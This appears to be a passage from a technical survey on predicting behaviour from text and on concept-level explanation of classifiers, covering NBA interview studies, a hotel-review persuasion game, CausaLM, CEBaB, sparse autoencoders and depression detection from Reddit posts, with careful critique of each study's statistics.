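| Pass risk | try, offensively, physical, intensity, pace | Willingness to take risks |
| Shot risk | shot, miss, make, three, field | Willingness to take risks |
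| Two-point distance | get, shot, ball, make, defense | Seems unrelated |
| Three-point distance | game, last, night, make, series | Seems unrelated |

For every measure except shot risk, the model's average confidence in "above" rose steadily as the topic took up more of the interview. Oved and colleagues suggest that the model could have learned something like the emotional state that sports psychologists describe.

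### Problems with the topic analysis

The topics show which kinds of interview correlate with which predictions. But the model did not use LDA to make its predictions, and the researchers did not test whether changing an interview's topics changed the model's output. "Aggressive" may correlate with predictions of more fouls because the model responds to aggressive language, or because reporters ask certain players about defence and the model recognises those players.

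The researchers also picked the strongest of 36 topics, so some association was bound to appear. Even if none of the topics were related to the predictions, the largest of 36 chance differences would typically be about two standard errors above zero. The researchers then plotted the model's confidence against the chosen topic in the same test interviews, so the rising curves partly result from the selection.

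The formula for choosing the topic can also favour a topic that is equally common in both groups of interviews. It adds up the topic's shares in the "above" interviews and subtracts the sum for the "below" interviews, without dividing by the number of interviews in each group. Suppose the model predicts "above" for 200 interviews and "below" for 67. A topic with an average share of 0.30 in both groups scores 0.30 × 200 − 0.30 × 67 = 39.9, while a topic with average shares of 0.10 and 0.02 scores only 18.7, so the formula would choose the first topic even though it has no relation to the prediction. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, this could be why some of the chosen topics consist of general words such as "game" and "last".

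The interpretations rest on intuition, and others are easy to find. The topic for points also contains "enjoy", "fan" and "basketball". Together with "fun" and "star", these words might come from interviews around the All-Star Game, an annual exhibition match, in which case the topic would identify an occasion rather than a mood. The paper is also inconsistent. It describes two of the seven topics as seemingly unrelated to their measures, but its conclusion counts six of the seven as intuitively related.

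Oved and colleagues also compared all 36 topics with the model's predictions. Topics associated with a higher predicted shot risk tended to be associated with shorter predicted two-point shots, which the researchers attribute to the league's shift from long two-point shots to three-point shots. That shift took place over years, so the same pattern would appear if the model were detecting which season an interview came from.

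Finally, the analysis concerns the model's predictions, which were wrong for 42.5% of the test interviews on fouls. Suppose the model predicts "above" for 70% of interviews that use the aggressive topic heavily and 50% of the others, and that each prediction is right 57.5% of the time in both groups. The player would then be above average after 0.7 × 0.575 + 0.3 × 0.425 = 53% of the first group and 50% of the second, so a 20-point difference in predictions would correspond to a 3-point difference in behaviour.

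### Testing for an emotional state

Researchers could first try to rule out simpler explanations by removing names from the interviews, training on early seasons and testing on later ones, and keeping some players out of training. They could also compare a model that sees only the questions with one that sees only the answers. Finally, they could give the statistical model the opponent, the last result and any injuries, and check whether the interview still improves its predictions. If it doesn't, there is little left for the players' emotions to explain.

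If the result holds, the next question is whether the model relies on emotional language. Researchers could rewrite answers to sound calmer or more anxious without changing the facts, and see whether the predictions change. They could also remove information about tone from the model's representations, for instance with CausaLM, a method by some of the same researchers.

Neither test would show that the player's emotions affected the game. If they did, a questionnaire about his mood should predict his performance, and the interview should improve the prediction less once his answers are included.

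According to the theory behind the study, the model of individual zones of optimal functioning, each athlete performs best at their own level of each emotion. One player may score most when calm and another when agitated. The theory therefore doesn't quite imply that a topic would go with more predicted points for every player. A proper test would estimate the effect of an emotion separately for each player, which is hardly possible with 9 interviews and difficult even with 122.

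A performance measure that depends less on opponents would also help. In *Relationship Between Pregame Tweet Content and NBA Player Performance*, Gibson uses accuracy on free throws, which players take without interference from defenders. Gibson thinks the performance measures in earlier studies of players' tweets were probably distorted.

### Later attempts

Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the same data with a newer model. *A Survey of Large Models in Sports* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers 241 papers published up to July 2025 and lists no later method for this data set. More recent work has mostly used other kinds of text or predicted other outcomes.

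In the closest successor, *The Eyes Have It!*, You, Choi and colleagues (2023) used 213 video interviews with professional golfers, without sound, to predict whether they would do relatively well or badly the next day. They first asked 20 people to guess the outcome for two videos each. Four people got both right, six got one right and ten got neither, for a total of 14 correct guesses out of 40. Coin tosses would produce about five people with two correct answers, so there is little reason to think that these four had special insight.

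You and colleagues nevertheless used what the successful guessers said to choose facial features for their model, mainly movements of the eyes and lips. The model reached an F1 of 0.60 with these features and background facts such as age and previous ranking, compared with 0.35 with the facial features alone and 0.48 with the background facts alone. They acknowledge that they had too few participants and videos to generalise about human insight.

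*Social Networks and Large Language Models for Division I Basketball* (Sprint, 2024) used language models to predict which college team would win from the teams' tweets. Xu and colleagues list the accuracy as 64.9%. This is not comparable with predicting a player's deviation from his own average, because a team's tweets can reveal how good the team is. *The Effect of Head Coaches' Post-Game Language on Subsequent Team Performance* examined press conferences by college football coaches in 2022 and 2023. Teams did worse in the next game when the coach's language focused more on avoiding failure. This is only an association, and it could arise because coaches of struggling teams have more failures to talk about.

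Language may also reveal stable traits rather than a passing state. In *Beyond the Box Score Using Psychological Metrics to Forecast NBA Success*, Farrell, Laity and colleagues predicted which college players would make an NBA team. Predictions from psychological measures derived from the players' language were correct 63% of the time, compared with 78% for playing statistics and 83% for the two combined.

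Oved and colleagues pointed out that many of the players they studied were still active, so new games could provide a further test. The league has since completed eight more seasons. Those games would also test a current language model better than the original ones, because its training text may include reports of how LeBron James played in 2016.

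## Predicting choices in games from text

A basketball player's interview can reflect the state of mind that affects his play, but other people's words may also change what a person does. Apel, Erev and colleagues (2020) studied this effect in *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games*, using a game about hotel reviews. Their model predicts the reader's choices rather than the writer's. They wanted to predict each choice and to find out which features of a review persuade people to take the hotel.

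### The hotel game

Apel and colleagues recruited players online and paired them at random for ten trials. One player, the expert, acts as a travel agent, and the other, the decision-maker, is the client. In each trial, the expert sees seven Booking.com reviews of one hotel, along with the scores the guests gave, and sends the decision-maker one review without its score. The decision-maker knows nothing else about the hotel and chooses whether to go or stay at home.

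The computer then draws one of the seven scores at random. A decision-maker who chose the hotel earns that score minus 8 points, and one who stayed at home earns nothing. The expert earns one point whenever the decision-maker chooses the hotel. Both players see the result before they move on to a different hotel.

The expert therefore has a reason to exaggerate. One hotel had scores of 3.3, 3.3, 6.3, 7.9, 8.3, 8.3 and 9.2, which average 6.66, so choosing it loses 1.34 points on average, but the expert can send the review that came with the 9.2. Another hotel with a 9.2 review averaged 9.54, and a decision-maker who reads an enthusiastic review can't be sure which kind of hotel it describes. As the game went on, experts exaggerated more and decision-makers chose the hotel slightly less often.

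People also reacted differently to words and numbers. In a separate experiment, 60 pairs played with scores alone. Decision-makers who saw a score below 8 chose the hotel significantly more often than those who read a review with a score in that range.

This design avoids some of the problems with the interviews. A model can't recognise the decision-maker from the text, because somebody else wrote it. A hotel's quality can affect the choice only through the review. The researchers also trained their models on 408 pairs and ten hotels and tested them on 101 new pairs and ten new hotels, so memorising the reviews would not help. However, they matched the new hotels closely to the old ones by score.

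### Accuracy and macro F1

The models received the reviews, choices and drawn scores from the zero to nine trials already played. For the remaining trials, they received only the reviews and had to predict each choice. The best model with all this information was a recurrent network that reads one trial at a time. It also predicts the choice rate, the share of the remaining trials in which the person will choose the hotel.

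Apel and colleagues turned the reviews into numbers in two ways. One was the CLS vector from the last layer of a frozen BERT-Base. The other was 42 yes-or-no features they devised after reading the training reviews, such as whether the positive part mentions the staff or whether the negative part is empty. Booking.com reviews have separate positive and negative parts, so such features are easy to define.

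| Input to the recurrent network | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted features and earlier trials | 76.9 | 70.5 |
| BERT vectors and earlier trials | 62.6 | 51.5 |
| Both kinds of text features and earlier trials | 71.8 | 61.2 |
| Hand-crafted features only | 78.8 | 72.0 |
| *No model: always predicting "hotel"* | 73.3 | 42.3 |
| *No model: random guesses in the training proportions* | 59.8 | 50.0 |

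("Earlier trials" means the person's choices and the scores drawn.)

By accuracy, the hand-crafted features are only 3.6 points better than always predicting "hotel". Macro F1 shows a much larger difference because it gives both choices equal weight, however rare one of them is. The F1 for one choice is

F1 = 2 × correct predictions of that choice / (times predicted + times it occurred)

and macro F1 is the average over the choices, usually multiplied by 100.

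Suppose people choose the hotel 73 times in 100 and stay at home 27 times. Always predicting "hotel" gives an F1 of 2 × 73 / (100 + 73) = 84.4 for the hotel and 0 for staying at home, so the macro F1 is 42.2. A second model correctly predicts 62 of the 73 hotel choices and 15 of the 27 decisions to stay at home. Its accuracy is 77%, only four points higher. Its F1 is still 84.4 for the hotel but rises to 56.6 for staying at home, so its macro F1 is 70.5. The counts are invented, but these F1 scores are very close to those of the real network with hand-crafted features, which scored 84.2 and 56.7 on the two choices. That network does better than always predicting "hotel" because it can identify many of the reviews that people turn down.

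Macro F1 can also make a model look better than it is. On this measure, the network with BERT vectors scores 9 points higher than the constant prediction, but random guessing scores almost 8 points higher than the constant prediction, so the network is only slightly better than guessing.

The hand-crafted features' lead is probably real, though less certain than the size of the test set suggests. The 101 test games contain 1,010 choices, but the model predicts the last choice in each game ten times, once for every possible number of earlier trials, and all the choices concern the same ten hotels.

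Removing the record of earlier trials raised this network's accuracy from 76.9% to 78.8%. The record helped some of the other models, so Apel and colleagues draw no conclusion about its value. In this game, a good description of the review seems to be enough to predict about as well as any of their models.

### Why BERT's vectors did worse

Apel and colleagues suggest that BERT may not capture the high-level meaning that their hand-crafted features record, such as an explicit statement that there was nothing to dislike. Their results point more towards a shortage of data. If BERT's vectors merely lacked this meaning, adding the hand-crafted features should have supplied it. But the network with both scored 9 points lower on macro F1 than the network with the hand-crafted features alone, so BERT's 768 extra numbers must have made its predictions worse.

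The training set also contains few different texts. Its 4,080 choices are based on at most 70 different reviews, seven for each of ten hotels. With 768 numbers per review, even a linear model can generally fit any pattern of responses to 70 texts, including patterns that don't hold for new hotels. A linear model using the 42 hand-crafted features is much less able to do this, and the researchers had chosen those features because they seemed relevant.

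BERT can also learn at least some of these features. Apel and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model on the training reviews to label the topics in the test reviews, and it was 96% accurate. That figure may slightly overstate the model's ability, since most topics are absent from most reviews. For the main comparison, they kept BERT frozen and used the CLS vector, despite Devlin and colleagues' warning about using it without fine-tuning. The comparison therefore shows only that one way of using BERT did badly with very little data, and BERT-style models may still be able to represent what persuades people.

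### Finding the features that persuade

A ranking of the hand-crafted features is also easy to read. A feature such as "says there is nothing negative about the hotel" is clearer than "spotless" or "nothing", which might appear in a list of important words. Apel and colleagues wanted such a ranking of features, but SHAP, the attribution method based on Shapley values, is hard to apply to a recurrent network, so they worked in two steps.

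They began with a simpler task that ignores the sequence of trials. A model built from decision trees received the 42 features of a single review and predicted the probability that a decision-maker would choose the hotel after reading it. SHAP then ranked the features by their average importance over the training set:

1. The positive part contains very strong praise, such as "stunning", "perfect" or "spotless".
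2. The negative part states explicitly that there is nothing negative about the hotel.
3. The negative part discusses the room.
4. The negative part contains words from a middle group of negative terms, such as "bad", "poor" or "too".

The second step tests whether these features also matter in the full game. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 600 other hotel reviews, training it to guess masked words and at the same time to recognise the top one, two, three or four features. They then fed its representations of the reviews into a recurrent network that predicts the choice rate. For comparison, they fine-tuned BERT to recognise the same number of randomly picked features, and averaged the results over five picks. In all four cases, the network's error was lower with the top features than with random ones. Random features helped little more than fine-tuning on masked words alone.

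Apel and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP finds features that correlate with a model's predictions, and that some of these may only accompany the features that persuade people. For example, the fourth feature's word group also includes "very", "really" and "everything", which are more likely to appear in a long complaint than in a short one. The tree model might use these words as a sign of length, while readers respond to the length itself or to the number of faults.

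The second step reduces a different worry, that the ranking is a quirk of the tree model. Features that also help a network in a harder task probably carry real information about people's choices. But a feature that is only correlated with the true cause would help in the same way, so the second step doesn't show that the features cause those choices.

Another weakness is the second step's measure of success, the typical error in the predicted choice rate. This error was 28.4 percentage points with ordinary BERT vectors and 24.6 with the hand-crafted features themselves, which the researchers treat as the best this network could do. Always predicting the average choice rate also gave an error of 24.6 points. Part of any improvement could therefore come from the network making fewer extreme predictions, whether or not it captures persuasion better. The comparison with random features makes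 this less likely, but it used only five random picks.

A game like this allows a much more direct test. Researchers could change "spotless" to "clean" in a review, show each version to randomly chosen decision-makers and compare how many choose the hotel. Any difference beyond chance would be an effect of the wording. This test would not work with LeBron James's interviews, because changing the transcript would not change how he played.

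### Stories written before the game

Ben-Porat, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Strategic Behavior from Free Text*, went back to predicting what the writer does, but from texts unrelated to the decision. They asked 271 students in Israel for a personal story or opinion of about 250 words. The students learned only afterwards that they would play three games, each once and against an unknown student.

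In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and choose to speed or stop. Speeding earns 14 points if the other driver stops and nothing if both speed. Stopping earns 2 or 6 points. In Box, each player picks one of two boxes, worth 16 and 12 points, and they share the contents if they pick the same one. In Door, players win only if they choose the same one of three doors.

Two graduate students drew up a list of 24 traits, such as "competitive", "kind" and "cynical", and online workers read the stories and rated how strongly each one showed each trait. The researchers did not use BERT or any other neural network to read the stories. A clustering algorithm grouped students whose stories had similar ratings, without using their moves. Each student's predicted move was the most common move among the other members of their group.

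| | Chicken | Box | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common move: accuracy | 57.6 | 69.0 | 43.2 |
| Most common move: macro F1 | 36.5 | 40.8 | 20.1 |
| Random guesses in the observed proportions: macro F1 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 33.2 |
| Trait groups, median setting: accuracy | 58.2 | 69.0 | 36.7 |
| Trait groups, median setting: macro F1 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 28.5 |
| Trait groups, best setting: accuracy | 61.2 | 65.3 | 36.5 |
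| Trait groups, best setting: macro F1 | 57.8 | 51.4 | 32.0 |

Ben-Porat and colleagues emphasise that the trait groups beat always predicting the most common move on macro F1. Random guessing also beats that baseline, and in Door it beats even the best setting of the trait groups. Chicken is the only game where there is much sign that the stories helped.

That sign is also weak. The "setting" is the number of groups, from 2 to 30, and the researchers picked the best and median settings by their results on the test data. They repeated the analysis with 5,000 random splits and took this as a guarantee of significance, but every split reuses the same 271 students. With that many students, the margin of error for the accuracy is about 6 points either way, and the best result in Chicken is only 3.6 points above the baseline.

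If the effect in Chicken is real, gender could be one of several reasons for it. Men tended to choose to speed, while women were evenly divided, and a personal story often reveals the writer's gender. The ratings might therefore partly be a proxy for gender. The study does not establish which traits go with which moves, so it does little to explain why anyone chose to speed. Ben-Porat and colleagues describe it as a call for larger experiments.

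### Equations for the decision-maker

The features of a review can't explain why two people who read it make different choices. One approach is to describe how a person responds to evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to trial transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In the paper's game, the prosecution presents evidence, and a language model plays the court and decides whether to convict.

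They gave the language model an equation for revising its belief that the defendant is guilty. One of these, Grether's model, can be written with odds:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (evidence ratio)^β

The evidence ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. When α and β are both 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. If the court starts with even odds and hears evidence with a ratio of 4, Bayes' rule gives odds of guilt of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. With β = 0.5, the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 0.67, so the court underreacts. With β = 2, it overreacts and reaches 0.94.

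Large models could follow such equations when the prompt described them, but small ones could not consistently. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained small models with a reward for coming close to the equation's answer. The training reduced the error in their beliefs by 26.5%, even for parameter values outside the training range. This error is the distance from the equation's answer, though, so it doesn't show how closely the models resemble people.

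A comparison with real verdicts is more relevant. The researchers estimated α and β from judges' verdicts in 446 court sessions with 56,623 cases and put these estimates in the prompt. The stronger models then matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% better than when the prompt described a persona for the judge. Some of this advantage may arise simply because the parameters reflect how readily a judge convicted.

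This work simulates decision-makers rather than explaining a text classifier. An equation of this kind, applied to the hotel game, might explain why one client trusts a glowing review and another doesn't, but it would not identify the words that made the review convincing.

### Transparent features on other kinds of text

Apel and colleagues wrote their features for hotel reviews. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a general set for persuasive text, with 55 features grouped under 15 headings such as evidence, politeness and urgency. Word lists and simple rules detect most of them, so a user can trace every score to particular words or patterns. People who compared pairs of texts without seeing the scores agreed with the index about which text had more of a given quality in 86.2% of 289 cases.

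Gong and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the 55 features and compared it with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and with GPT-4o, which received only a short prompt. The UKP and IBM data sets record which of two arguments people judged better. CMV records whether a reply in an online discussion changed the original poster's mind, and the Anthropic data record whether readers' opinions shifted after they read an argument. The table gives accuracy, then F1 for the "persuasive" label alone.

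| Data set | Persuasion Index | RoBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKP | 77.5 / 76.8 | 69.7 / 69.0 | 85.5 / 84.2 |
| IBM | 59.0 / 59.0 | 54.3 / 44.0 | 65.0 / 58.6 |
| CMV | 58.5 / 58.8 | 51.0 / 52.8 | 52.8 / 49.2 |
| Anthropic | 53.3 / 43.2 | 54.0 / 33.3 | 32.8 / 49.0 |

They conclude that giving up an opaque model sacrifices less predictive power than people often assume. By F1, the index leads on two data sets and trails GPT-4o on the other two, by more than 7 points on UKP. GPT-4o's lead on the Anthropic data is misleading, because it called almost every argument persuasive. About a third of them were, so always answering "persuasive" would also give an F1 of about 49. Always answering "not persuasive" would be right about 67% of the time, more often than any of the three models.

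The opaque models could also have done better. Gong and colleagues did not tune RoBERTa's training settings, and its results varied greatly between runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model with a more careful prompt might widen the gap. The results show that transparent features can compete with modest alternatives, but not that choosing transparency generally sacrifices little accuracy.

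The features make it easy to check whether a pattern holds across data sets. Logical connections between sentences were among the strongest signs of a convincing argument on UKP, but made no clear difference on the other three data sets. Signs of engagement, such as personal pronouns and questions to the reader, were associated with less persuasive texts on all four. The four highest-ranked features in the hotel game come from at most 70 reviews of ten hotels, so they would need to be checked on other data sets before anyone used them to advise hotels in general.

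## Explaining predictions by concepts instead of words

Concepts are units of meaning larger than a word, such as a topic, a tone or the quality of a restaurant's food. Explanations that use them can be more useful than scores for single words. A hotel manager can do more with "guests like reviews that state there was nothing to dislike" than with a high score for the word "nothing". Apel and colleagues' hand-crafted review features and the topics in Oved and colleagues' analysis of basketball interviews both offer this advantage.

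A concept is also more than the words that usually express it. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2020) gives the example of a news article about a politician. If the politician's name is deleted, a classifier can probably still identify the politician from the rest of the text. A score for the name alone would therefore understate how much a model relies on the politician's identity. A probe could show that the identity is decodable from the hidden vectors, but not that the prediction depends on it.

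A concept-level explanation, in the strict sense used here, answers a what-if question:

effect of a concept = prediction if the concept were different − actual prediction

Measuring a concept's effect on a prediction requires changing the concept while keeping everything else in the text the same, but the altered text usually doesn't exist. When concepts occur together, comparing the average prediction for texts that contain the concept with the average for texts that don't gives a wrong estimate of its effect.

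Suppose a model predicts whether hotel guests will return. It lowers the probability by 0.10 if a review complains about noise and by 0.20 if it complains about the room. Of the reviews that complain about noise, 80% also complain about the room, compared with 30% of the others. The average prediction for reviews that complain about noise will be lower than for the others by 0.10 + 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20, which is twice the real effect of noise. Room complaints are a confounder, meaning that they vary with the concept under study and also affect the prediction.

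### Training BERT to forget a concept

Feder and colleagues avoid writing altered texts by altering the encoder instead. Concept erasure with INLP or LEACE deletes directions from finished vectors, whereas their method, CausaLM, trains a second version of BERT that has forgotten the concept:

1. Choose the concept to forget and a control concept to keep, usually one that tends to occur with it.
2. Continue BERT's pretraining on texts from the task, with two small classifiers attached. One predicts the concept to forget and the other predicts the control concept.
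3. Train both classifiers to be accurate, but adjust BERT so that the first one fails and the second one succeeds.
4. Train one classifier for the actual task on the new encoder and another on ordinary BERT, then compare their predictions for each test text.

The third step comes from a minus sign in the quantity that BERT's training minimises:

loss = masked-word error + next-sentence error + control-concept error − λ × forgotten-concept error

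BERT can lower this loss by making the last error larger, and λ sets that error's weight. Meanwhile, the classifier for the forgotten concept is trained to make the same error smaller, so BERT's training has to keep removing whatever clues the classifier finds. The masked-word and next-sentence tasks help preserve the rest of what BERT has learned.

Feder and colleagues measure the concept's effect on a text by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the labels. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 with ordinary BERT and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 with the new encoder, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. They then average the effects over the test texts.

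### A test with known answers

Feder and colleagues needed texts for which they knew the true effect, so they generated 33,738 sentences from 42 templates. Each sentence expresses a mood, such as joy or anger, which the classifier has to name. Every sentence has a twin that differs only in gender, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym" and "Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym". The true effect of gender is the average change in the ordinary classifier's output between twins, which CausaLM has to estimate without using the twins. CausaLM's control concept was race, which the names also suggest.

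The data has three versions, which differ in how strongly gender is correlated with mood. The table compares CausaLM with the difference between average predictions and with an estimate based on INLP.

| Correlation of gender with mood | True effect | CausaLM | Difference between averages | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
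| 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |

CausaLM's estimate was closest to the true effect each time. INLP overestimated the effect by a factor of two to four, possibly because it does nothing to protect the control concept. Kumar and colleagues later showed that leaving it unprotected can badly distort a conclusion.

CausaLM's estimates for gender are all too high, though. One likely reason is that it compares two separately trained classifiers, which would disagree a little even if neither used gender. CausaLM uses absolute differences, so these disagreements add to the estimate instead of cancelling out. The same thing may have happened with race. When race was almost uncorrelated with mood, its true effect was 0.014 and CausaLM's estimate was 0.046. A small estimated effect is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a concept.

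The two columns also measure slightly different effects, since the twins switch gender while CausaLM removes it, a limitation Feder and colleagues acknowledge. Real texts are also messier than these template sentences, which the researchers designed so that gender had no confounders beyond the ones they knew about.

For the many concepts without twins, Feder and colleagues suggest checking whether new classifiers can still predict the forgotten concept and the control concept from the altered encoder. For gender, accuracy on the forgotten concept fell to slightly above chance. Accuracy on the control concepts fell by only 2 to 10 percentage points across their experiments. They also applied the method to topics in product and film reviews. The topic most typical of film reviews had its largest estimated effect on film reviews (0.207) and its smallest on reviews of electronics (0.140). One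 would expect that order, but it doesn't show that either number is right.

### Reviews edited one concept at a time

Paid workers can write the altered texts. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable. They asked workers to change what each review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leave the rest alone. In one illustration, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The collection grew to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled every text for each aspect, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, most of the labellers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

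These edits let researchers measure a concept's effect on a classifier directly, by running the classifier on both versions. The edits also show how the same change affects human ratings. The table gives the average rise in stars when an aspect changes from negative to positive, for people and for a BERT model fine-tuned to predict their ratings.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
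|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real effects. It puts the effects in the right order, but service and ambiance affect its predictions 45% and 37% more strongly than they affect people's ratings. Some of this gap may come from averaging over different sets of reviews. If the gap is real, a restaurant owner who used even a perfect explanation of BERT to understand the ratings would overestimate the effect of service and spend too much on it.

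Abraham and colleagues mainly wanted to know which explanation methods could predict the change in BERT's output without seeing the edited review. They compared CausaLM, INLP and four other methods with a simple baseline. To estimate how BERT's output for the lobster review would change if the food were bad, the baseline picks another real review with bad food, good decor and bad service, and subtracts BERT's output for the lobster review from BERT's output for the other review. A separate classifier labels the aspects.

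The baseline did best overall. INLP predicted the direction of the change in BERT's output as well as the baseline did, and S-Learner, which predicts BERT's output from the aspect labels alone, was also competitive on some measures. TCAV and ConceptSHAP did little or no better than random guessing at predicting the direction of the change.

The comparison slightly favoured the baseline, which was given the information that the food was to become bad, while CausaLM and INLP can only estimate what happens when a concept disappears from the text. Still, the result is a serious setback for the more elaborate methods, and two of CausaLM's developers were among the researchers who reported it. The researchers suspect that the baseline and INLP benefit from staying close to the original model, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. INLP's good result doesn't contradict its poor one in the gender experiment,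 because a measure of direction ignores how large the estimated effect is.

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) also uses approximate matches. It trains a second model to imitate the first model's output for both the actual text and a text that approximates the altered version.

Researchers could use edited texts in the same way for a model that predicts behaviour. They could rewrite a guest's complaint about noise and see whether the predicted chance of a return visit changes. But they couldn't compare that change with a change in the guest's actual behaviour, because nobody can say what the guest would have done after a quieter night.

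### Finding concepts that nobody listed

CausaLM and CEBaB both need someone to name the concepts in advance. That is easy for restaurants and much harder for behaviour, where the useful concepts may be ones that nobody has thought of. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, propose a method that searches for them. It needs a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as headlines and how often readers clicked on them. It works in three steps:

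1. Train a sparse autoencoder on vectors that represent the headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature in plain language, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of features and rebuilds each vector from just a few of them. If x is the vector for a headline, dₖ is the direction of feature k and zₖ is how strongly that feature is present, then

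x ≈ Σ zₖdₖ, with most zₖ equal to 0

Suppose there are three features with directions (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and a headline has the vector (2, 1, 2). The network can rebuild this vector as 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 0), without the third feature. If the first feature is also strong in other headlines about shocking events and weak elsewhere, someone can put its meaning into words. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the original numbers in BERT's vectors seldom keep the same meaning across data sets.

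Each description is a hypothesis about what attracts clicks, and it needs to be tested on headlines that were not used to find it. People or a language model can mark which of the new headlines mention surprise or shock, and researchers can then test whether the marked ones get more clicks. This guards against descriptions that don't fit their features and features that predicted clicks only by luck. If a thousand features had no relation to clicks, about 50 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines the search for hypotheses with statistical tests designed for large numbers of them.

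On artificial data, where the right answers are known, the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* identified them better than competing methods, with an F1 score at least 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Its hypotheses were also more predictive on real data.

These hypotheses improve on Oved and colleagues' topics because they describe clicks themselves rather than a model's predictions, but that doesn't make them causal. Headlines that express shock may get more clicks because the stories are shocking, whatever the wording. A news site could test this by writing two headlines for the same story, one that expresses shock and one that doesn't, and showing each to randomly chosen visitors.

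Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They think this explains the mixed results researchers have reported. On this view, a hotel might use a sparse autoencoder to discover that complaints about breakfast queues are worth looking into, but editing reviews would be a better way to measure how much a classifier relies on those complaints.

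### Depression in a post and in a person

Detecting depression from social media is a hard case because it mixes the two kinds of label. Anyone can see that "I feel exhausted every day" expresses tiredness, but whether the writer has depression is a fact about the person, and establishing it takes at least a questionnaire and preferably a clinical interview. Researchers often use a third label that falls between these two, which is how severe the depression in a single post appears to be.

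*AttentionDep* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) predicts that third label. Its model, which isn't BERT-style, passes fixed word vectors through a recurrent network and several attention layers, and combines them with 6,371 facts about mental health, drawn mainly from Wikipedia. It sorts Reddit posts into four levels of severity. On a version of F1 that accounts for the order of the levels, it scored 0.795, compared with 0.742 for the best competitor and 0.724 for BERT.

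The researchers say the attention weights give insight into the model's decisions and call them a "bridge between statistical learning and clinical interpretability". Their evidence is a handful of example posts with the heavily weighted words and word pairs highlighted. In a post labelled moderate, "abusive relationship" received more weight than either word alone. In a post labelled severe, "diagnosed anxiety" was weighted heavily. Both phrases look clinically relevant, so the explanations are plausible.

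Ibrahimov and colleagues did not test whether the attention weights are also faithful. They could have deleted "abusive relationship" and run the model again, or compared the weights with gradients. They mention that scholars disagree about attention, and cite Wiegreffe and Pinter as confirming that attention weights reflect the importance of features. This overstates what Wiegreffe and Pinter found, since they also trained a model that classified film reviews normally with misleading weights.

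There are specific reasons to doubt that the attention weights explain this model's predictions. The recurrent network mixes information between words before the first attention layer, the situation in which Jain and Wallace found the weakest agreement. It is also unclear what the weight on a word pair means, because the weights in the printed formula belong to entries in the collection of facts, but the model multiplies them by vectors for word pairs. The researchers showed that adding word pairs and medical facts makes the model more accurate. This supports the model's design but doesn't test whether the highlighted words explain its predictions.

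Ibrahimov and colleagues list earlier models for anorexia, suicide risk and depression that also used attention weights as explanations. They suggest that future work measure how well the weights correspond to features relevant to depression.

### Passages that a reader can check

Another approach is to show the passage in which someone describes a symptom. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) does this when predicting how Reddit users answered the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire with 21 items, such as sadness, guilt and tiredness, each scored from 0 to 3. Earlier systems searched a user's history for posts whose vectors were similar to the vector of an item's wording. A post advising a friend about insomnia will resemble the item on sleep, even if its writer sleeps well.

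Manduru and Domeniconi's system, SREE, uses Gemma 3, a text-generating model with 27 billion parameters. The model extracts from each post the shortest passage in which the writer describes a symptom of their own, and the system discards any passage that doesn't appear word for word in the post. The system then picks a small, varied set of passages for each item. The model judges whether these passages concern the user and predicts the answer unless they clearly don't.

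That last check is necessary because extraction makes errors that can't be detected from a similarity score. Gemma labelled "they get really violent" as a sign of agitation, although the writer was describing children at a clinic. It also labelled "Punished for our sins", from a discussion of theology, as a feeling of being punished.

For 20 users, the researchers could compare the selected posts with sentences that annotators had marked as expressing symptoms. SREE selected 86 posts per user, and 17% of them contained a marked sentence. The best earlier method selected about 143 per user, and 10% of them contained one. SREE found slightly fewer of the marked posts (68% against 73%). Most of SREE's selections still don't match the annotations, but some of these may be correct because the annotators had not examined every sentence.

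Predicting the answers is much harder than finding the passages. The first two results columns below cover only items for which SREE found a passage. The rest cover the whole questionnaire, with SREE scoring items without a passage as 0. They show how often the total falls into the right one of four severity categories. The last column, which the researchers don't report, follows from the number of users in each category.

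| Users | Exact answers, SREE | Exact answers, best other method | Right category, SREE | Right category, best other method | Common-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
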